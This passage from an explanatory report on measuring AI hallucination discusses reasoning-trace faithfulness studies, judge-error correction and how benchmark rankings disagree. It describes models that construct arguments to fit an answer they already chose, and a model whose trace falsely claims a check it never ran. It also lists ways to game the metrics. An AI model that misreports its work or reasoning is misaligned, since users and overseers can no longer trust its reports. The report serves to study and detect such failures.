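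Some of the decorative steps were checks of earlier work. These are the hardest steps to test by altering the trace. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, so deleting it can't show whether the model really checked or only wrote the words. A researcher could instead plant an error just before the check and see whether the model catches it.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. The answer may have depended on the step, or a gap in the text may have confused the model, as seems to have happened with o4-mini.

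### Questions whose answers must differ

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without altering their reasoning traces. They asked pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes. If a model answers no to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong, and a factor absent from the traces may have determined the answers.

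In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 attempts, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, an objection that was absent from its reasoning about the first question.

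The study has 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy is one where that leaning points to the wrong answer.

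The last two conditions tie the error to a general preference for one answer, which is the influence the trace leaves out.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

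All of these models are at least a year old. The differences between the lowest rates mean little, since 0.04% is two pairs and 0.14% is seven. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs, nearly a hundred, are still ambiguous, so a few badly worded questions could account for either figure. Ambiguity had a large effect before they tightened their filter, when earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

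A low rate also doesn't show that the traces accurately report how the model reached its answers. A model that answers both questions correctly always passes, even if it reached the answers immediately and generated the arguments afterwards. The test can detect misreporting only when the model also answers wrongly. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this limit and treat consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for a trace to match the model's internal computation.

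Allowing more reasoning did not always lower the rate of misreported reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. With 1,024 tokens, the model gave no clear answer in at least one of its ten attempts on 27% of the questions, often because it lacked information. With 64,000, this fell to 6.5%. On some questions that it had declined to answer at the lower limit, it made up reasons for a yes or a no at the higher one.

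Some of the contradictions may also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film when answering the first question and another when answering the second. At least one trace would then contain a false date, the kind of error the previous section covers, but each trace would accurately report how the model reached its answer.

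Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the type of argument did not in a median of 52% of those pairs, so recall could explain about half of the cases. In a median of 18%, only the argument changed, as in the river example. Those cases are the best evidence that models sometimes construct an argument to fit an answer. The researchers also found signs of the preference for yes or no in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

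### When the model settles on its answer

A third approach is to use that internal activity to estimate when the model settles on an answer, and to compare this with when the trace states it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* for nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven reasoning tests.

The logit lens converts the intermediate result from one of a language model's layers into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Li and colleagues use it after each step of the reasoning trace to read off the probability of the correct answer. If the probability is above 0.3, they treat the model as having settled on that answer. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. The alignment score is the share of steps at which the two checks agree.

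In a ten-step trace, if the internal estimate passes 0.3 at step 3 and the answer first appears in the trace at step 9, the two disagree from step 3 to step 8. They agree on the other four steps, so the score is 40%.

The average over all models and tests was 61.9%. Scores varied far more by test than by model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91% on a test of symbolic logic, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4% on ProsQA, a planning test.

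Both parts of the comparison are approximate. A trace that lists several possible answers counts as having stated the right one as soon as that answer appears, even if the model hasn't chosen it yet. Because the estimate tracks only the correct answer, a model that has settled firmly on a wrong one looks undecided. Other techniques for reading internal activity mostly gave the same results. Li and colleagues also removed the signal from the model's internal state, which in one setting changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases. This suggests that the signal affects the answer, although that setting had only 20 problems and they reported the strongest of several attempts.

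In the study, 58.0% of detected mismatches were labeled "confabulated", meaning that the two measures disagree at that step and the internal estimate barely moves. Li and colleagues take these to be steps where the model's answer is already settled but the trace still reads as deliberation. The percentage is a share of 168,302 alerts from five overlapping detectors, and one step can set off several, so it doesn't mean that 58% of steps or traces were invented. Li and colleagues write that "confabulated" describes the pattern over time, and they make no strong claim about whether these steps did useful work that their estimate missed.

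Some of the confabulated steps may not come from a model settling on an answer early and continuing to write. A separate detector flags cases where the model settles at least two steps before the trace gives the answer, but 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without such an alert. If early settling were the usual cause, more of them should coincide with an alert. Part of the 58.0% may instead come from steps where the trace has already mentioned the answer but the internal estimate remains low.

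Li and colleagues tested whether the confabulated steps affected the answer. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This difference is weaker evidence if confabulated steps tend to come late, since a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place. They also report that the settled answer never changed during a confabulated step, but that follows largely from the definition, which requires the estimate to stay nearly constant.

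These results make it likely that the final answer didn't need much of this text. They don't rule out that the model was checking its answer, because replacing a check that confirmed the answer with other text would also leave accuracy unchanged. Li and colleagues still think the results make checking less likely.

Reasoning with low alignment can still be useful. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 98.3% of the ProsQA problems correctly with an alignment score of only 33%. Across 35 combinations of model and test, writing out the reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where alignment was lowest, although ProsQA accounts for much of that pattern. An early step in the reasoning may allow the model to settle on an answer before the trace ends.

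### Whether this is hallucination

An invented search is clearly a hallucination. If a model writes "I searched the court records" and the log contains no such search, the model has made a false statement about an event. To count it as a hallucination under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, the evaluator only has to include the log in the reference.

Correct steps that the answer didn't depend on count as hallucination only if they are also presented as a record of how the model reached its answer. The step "3 × 12 = 36" is true however the model arrived at £14. Similarly, mathematicians routinely publish proofs that leave out the guesses and failed attempts by which they found the result, and nobody calls those proofs false.

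Some reasoning traces state what caused the model's decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests models' explanations by experiment, gives an example in which a model attributes its choice to the fame of the television show *Phineas and Ferb*. A researcher can test this explanation by varying how famous the options are and checking whether the choice changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the explanation is false in the same way as a claim to have run a search that never happened.

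Omissions are harder to classify, and the same study found traces that name no wrong cause but leave out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and its trace includes the true statement that the applicant's income is low. Experiments show that changing the income doesn't affect the decision, but changing the postcode reverses it. The trace misleads the applicant about why the loan was rejected, even though every sentence in it is true.

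The loan case is the best argument for counting unfaithful traces as hallucinations, because the trace does the same harm as a false statement. But whether a trace is a hallucination would then depend on what readers assume it to be. An unused calculation misleads someone who reads the trace as a statement of reasons, but not someone who treats it as scratch paper. Counting every unused step as a hallucination would also include the second line in the ticket example and any successful check that the answer didn't need.

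The better rule is to count a step as invented reasoning when it misstates what the model did or why. Evaluators can separately report how much the answer depended on the written steps. They should also report important omissions, such as the postcode, along with the experiment that revealed them, because no judge could find them by reading the trace alone.

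## Where the three measures disagree and what each one costs

Suppose a user gives a model the annual report of Harrow Pumps, an imaginary manufacturer, and asks for a summary based only on that document. The report puts revenue at £48 million, but the accounts that the company filed with the government give £44 million. The report also mentions "our chief executive" without naming her. The model writes:

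"Harrow Pumps had revenue of £48 million. Its chief executive, Ruth Okafor, plans a second factory in Leeds. It will employ 200 people and open next spring."

Okafor is the chief executive, and the details about the factory are true and come from the report. Three of the four sentences in the reasoning trace are accurate, including one that gives the report's revenue figure as £48 million. The fourth is "I checked the revenue against the company's filing", but the log shows that the model never opened a filing.

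| Item | Closed-domain hallucination? | Uncorroborated claim? | Invented reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's name | Yes, the report doesn't contain it | No, the company's website confirms it | No, the trace doesn't mention it |
| Revenue of £48 million | No, the report contains it | Yes, the filed accounts contradict it | No, the trace correctly states what the report gives |
| "I checked the revenue against the company's filing" | Not examined, because it isn't in the summary | Not examined, because it isn't in the summary | Yes, the log shows no such check |

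Each measure finds one problem, and all three problems are different. The summary makes five claims (the revenue, the name, the factory, the jobs and the opening date), so its closed-domain rate and its rate of uncorroborated claims are both 20%. A reader who saw only those two rates might think both measures had flagged the same claim. One of the four sentences in the trace is bad, so the trace's rate is 25%.

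Improving the answer on one measure can make it worse on another. If the model replaced £48 million with the correct £44 million, the uncorroborated rate would fall to zero, but the closed-domain rate would double to 40%. If it instead left out Okafor's name, the closed-domain rate would fall to zero, but the uncorroborated rate would rise from 20% to 25%, because the false revenue figure would be one of four claims rather than one of five.

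The verdicts also depend on what the judge can see. If newspapers had copied the £48 million from the report, a judge that searches the web might accept the figure. A judge that read the trace without the log would have no reason to doubt the check.

### Do the rankings agree?

A model that does well on one measure might still tend to do well on the others. A researcher could test this by ranking the same models on two of the measures and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

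Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents results from Vectara's summaries and AA-Omniscience's short questions together. Hallucination rates range from 1.8% to 5.4% for the 15 models in its Vectara chart, and from 22% to 94% for the 26 in its AA-Omniscience chart. Stanford HAI rightly warns that the scales aren't directly comparable. A rank correlation would avoid that problem, but it requires the same models in both charts, and they have none in common. The closest match is between two versions of DeepSeek V3.2.

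Three older models appear on both leaderboards, but Vectara's announcement reports only that their rates were above 10%.

| Model | Vectara | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (experimental version on Vectara) | 5.3% | 82% |
| Grok 4 | above 10% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | above 10% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | above 10% | 91% |

These figures show that the two measures can rank a pair of models differently. DeepSeek has a lower rate than Grok 4 on summaries but a higher one on short questions, while its rate is lower than GPT-OSS-120B's on both. The figures are not enough to compute a rank correlation, because the order of the last three models on Vectara is unknown.

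Two of Stanford HAI's explanations could mislead readers. It attributes the rise in the top Vectara rates, which were 1.3% to 2.9% the previous year, to a different set of models, but Vectara had also replaced its articles and rewritten its prompt. It also says that a lower percentage on either test means more factual output or better acknowledgement of uncertainty. That isn't true of Vectara's test, because a summary that copies the false £48 million passes.

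Google's FACTS tests allow a small comparison on the same models. They include a grounding test, which checks answers against a supplied document, and a closed-book test of factual questions. These are the accuracy scores in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*:

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
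| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

GPT-5 and Gemini swap places between the grounding and closed-book rankings, and Claude is last on both, so Spearman's *ρ* is 0.5. This is no evidence of agreement, because half of all possible orders of three models would give 0.5 or more. The size of the gaps is more informative. The scores differ by 7.5 points on grounding and by nearly 46 on closed-book questions, though Claude's low closed-book score may partly reflect abstentions.

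Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Leaderboards also list the same model more than once, and counting each entry separately would make the sample look larger than it is. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 holds two of the top three places for accuracy on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, at different reasoning settings.

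A correlation with Vectara's ranking could also be very different depending on which AA-Omniscience score the researcher used. Claude models have the three highest accuracy scores on that leaderboard, but none of the three lowest hallucination rates.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, allows a better comparison because it tested 37 Chinese and American models on both factual errors and departures from the context. Two versions of GPT-5 came first and second, but GPT-5 did much worse on the leaderboards above. The Hong Kong tests were in Chinese and used different questions, so language or difficulty could also explain the difference.

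Rankings can change even when two tests measure the same thing. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' rankings on a fixed set of hallucination tests and on newly generated ones. The top four kept their places, but models moved by 3.5 places on average and by as many as 9. If a model ranked fifth on summaries and eighth on short questions, the difference could come from the choice of questions alone.

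Some tests can't support a ranking of models. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) labels ten types of hallucination and seven types of imagination, but it could reliably tell the two models apart in only 3.3% of pairs. It therefore draws conclusions only about the models as a group.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a fairly strong rank correlation (0.74) between how accurately models wrote descriptions in Chinese and how precisely they located hallucinated passages in Chinese text. The study suggests that both tasks depend on remembered facts. If so, the result is a reason to choose a knowledgeable model as a judge, but it doesn't show that such a model will keep to a source text.

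### Automatic metrics against human labels

Rankings can also disagree because the software makes mistakes. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six types of automatic metric on responses from 37 models. They used four datasets of dialogue and question answering, two of which already had human labels for hallucination. The table shows how well the metrics matched those labels on five subsets of the data.

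| Metric | How it works | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A language model judges the response | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combines the other five | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q² | Turns the response into questions and answers them from the source | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic | A classifier trained on dialogue | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | Compares the meaning of response and source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
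| UniEval consistency | A trained evaluator of factual agreement | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report that random guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. They conclude that GPT-4 is the most reliable metric and that the others don't consistently agree with people. The evidence for GPT-4's lead is weaker than the averages suggest, because they scored the metrics in two different ways. They scored GPT-4 and Critic by weighted F1, which depends on the metrics' final yes-or-no verdicts, and the other four by the area under a precision–recall curve, which depends on how well the metrics order the responses. Only Critic is directly comparable with GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than Critic on three of the five subsets.

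The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. On two subsets, Knowledge-BERTScore and the UniEval metric labelled every response a hallucination. Their scores there still looked respectable because human annotators had given the large majority of those responses the same label.

The metrics also disagreed about refusals. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, and they scored poorly on Knowledge-BERTScore because a refusal has little in common with the source. GPT-4 and Critic gave the same models good scores because a refusal contains nothing false.

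These results cover older models and don't include summarisation. A newer study, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), measures the kind of error that Okafor's name would cause. It examines what happens when a benchmark meant to test whether answers are true gets its labels from a judge that compares the answers with a reference text. The judge wrongly flagged 52.9% of the factually correct answers, and 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra details.

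The published counts imply 138 correct answers, of which the judge flagged 73 before the change and 32 after. Removing the details cleared 45 answers and caused 4 new false alarms, so most of the wrong labels came from true additions. The remaining 32 must have other causes. The researchers accept that comparison with the source is the right test for a summary, but it is a mistake to treat its labels as a measure of truth.

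### Correcting a rate for judge error

If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the rate. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate and *o* the rate the judge reports. A judge with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* flags a share *s* of the hallucinated items and, wrongly, a share 1 − *c* of the faithful ones. The reported rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

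*o* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*)

Collecting the terms in *h* gives

*o* = *h* × (*s* + *c* − 1) + 1 − *c*

and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*o* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of summaries as hallucinated. The true rate is then 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 67 are hallucinated, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 faithful ones, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms.

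A correction can also raise a rate. If the same judge reports 40%, the true rate is about 47%. The judge's missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 20%, so it overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. As models hallucinate less, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate.

The formula comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval. Evaluators estimate *s* and *c* from a calibration set, a sample of items that people have also labelled. With *n* test items, *m*₀ faithful calibration items and *m*₁ hallucinated ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

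[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

In the example above, 1,000 test summaries and 200 calibration items of each kind give a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%, which is wider than the range across the 15 models in Stanford HAI's Vectara chart. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so the evaluator would gain more from labelling extra faithful summaries than extra hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

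### When the correction fails

The formula requires *s* + *c* to be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the judge flags the same share of hallucinated and faithful items, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, the correction magnifies small errors. If *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.1, a one-point error in the reported percentage becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

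Error rates measured on one set of items may also be wrong for another. On *FaithBench*, FaithJudge had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the FaithJudge leaderboard. With these figures, the formula gives a true rate of about −10%, which is impossible. At those error rates, the judge would flag about 13% of responses even if all of them were faithful, but it flagged only about 6%. *FaithBench* consists of deliberately difficult passages, so the judge probably makes fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's other tasks.

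A judge's error rates may also differ between models, which can change the order in which its raw verdicts rank them. If the error rates are the same for every model, the raw verdicts understate the gaps between models but preserve their order. Suppose one model hallucinates in 6% of its summaries and another in 8%, and the judge catches 80% of the hallucinations from both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's faithful summaries but only 2% of the second's, the reported rates are 9.5% and 8.2%, and the worse model appears better. Applying the same correction to both models doesn't restore the right order.

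In Vectara's review of 50 articles, HHEM missed most of the hallucinated summaries by DeepSeek-V3 but few of those by DeepSeek-R1. Vectara selected these articles for conflicting verdicts, so the difference is probably smaller on other articles.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in *s* + *c* − 1 between the models being judged. Two language models judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had correctly answered university-level questions with known answers. On biology questions, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's when Mistral Large was the judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 when Gemma 4 31B was the judge. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

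Uncorrected verdicts were also misleading in mathematics, where the judges did better. The true difference in accuracy was 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction.

One remedy is to have people label some answers from every model in the comparison. A method called PPI++ starts with one model's human-labelled rate and refines it using the judge's verdicts on that model's remaining answers, giving the verdicts less weight if they match the human labels poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals included the true difference about as often as they should, even with poor judges. However, each model needs a new set of human labels, which removes part of the saving from using an automatic judge.

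A correction can't be more accurate than the human labels it relies on. If annotators disagree about whether "diverse" is a fair inference from a passage, the corrected rate depends on whose labels the evaluator used. Evaluators also need labels for what they want to measure, so they can't use the formula to turn a closed-domain rate into a rate of false claims unless people have labelled which claims are false.

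### The trade-offs

The table separates the two ways of checking claims about the world and the two kinds of invented reasoning, because their costs differ.

| What the measure counts | Cost per item | What the reference covers | Access needed | Easy ways to game it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content absent from the source text | Low, with one detector call per summary | The whole source text and nothing else | Source text and answer | Copy a sentence, or decline difficult documents | Summaries and questions about documents |
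| Uncorroborated claims in long answers | High, with several searches per claim | Whatever the judge can find | Answer and a search tool | Add obvious truths, or details nobody can check | Biographies, explanations and research |
| Wrong answers to short questions | Low once the answer key exists | Only the questions in the key | Answer | Abstain | Testing what a model knows and when it should abstain |
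| False steps in a trace | High, with one judgement per sentence | Prompt, outside sources and the rules of logic | Full trace | Add harmless steps, or write fewer | Training, debugging and worked solutions for students |
| Misreported work | Low for actions in a log, high for the causes of an answer | Tool use, but not unwritten reasoning | Trace or final message, log, and for causes the ability to rerun the model | Avoid describing the work | Supervising agents that act for a user |

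The three measures take very different amounts of work. For 100 summaries with five claims each, a detector that judges whole summaries runs 100 times. A checker that makes up to three searches per claim, like OpenAI's, could need 1,500 searches. Testing whether each sentence in a reasoning trace affects the answer takes one rerun per sentence, so 100 traces of 50 sentences would need 5,000 reruns. People are slower still. The two students who checked claims for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim, and at that speed 500 claims would take more than 40 hours.

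A company can therefore run a cheap measure on every answer and an expensive one on a random sample. But it shouldn't use the cheap measure to choose which answers get the expensive check. If it used web searches to check only the summaries that the closed-domain detector had flagged, it would never check a summary that copied the false revenue figure from its source and added nothing.

When a mistake could do serious harm, a single hallucination may matter more than the average rate. Artificial Analysis applies this principle in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test with 120 private legal tasks. The test compares each document the model produces with the task's source documents, and work with a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Because only material hallucinations count, judges have some room to overlook a harmless true addition, but they must also decide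 what matters in a legal document.

Access is often a bigger obstacle than cost when measuring invented reasoning, because outsiders can't read the full traces of many closed models. A company that uses such a model can still log its tool calls and compare them with its final message. In the Harrow Pumps case, this comparison would miss the invented check, because the model mentioned it only in the trace. The company could instead require the model to list in its answer every document it opened, and then compare the list with the log.
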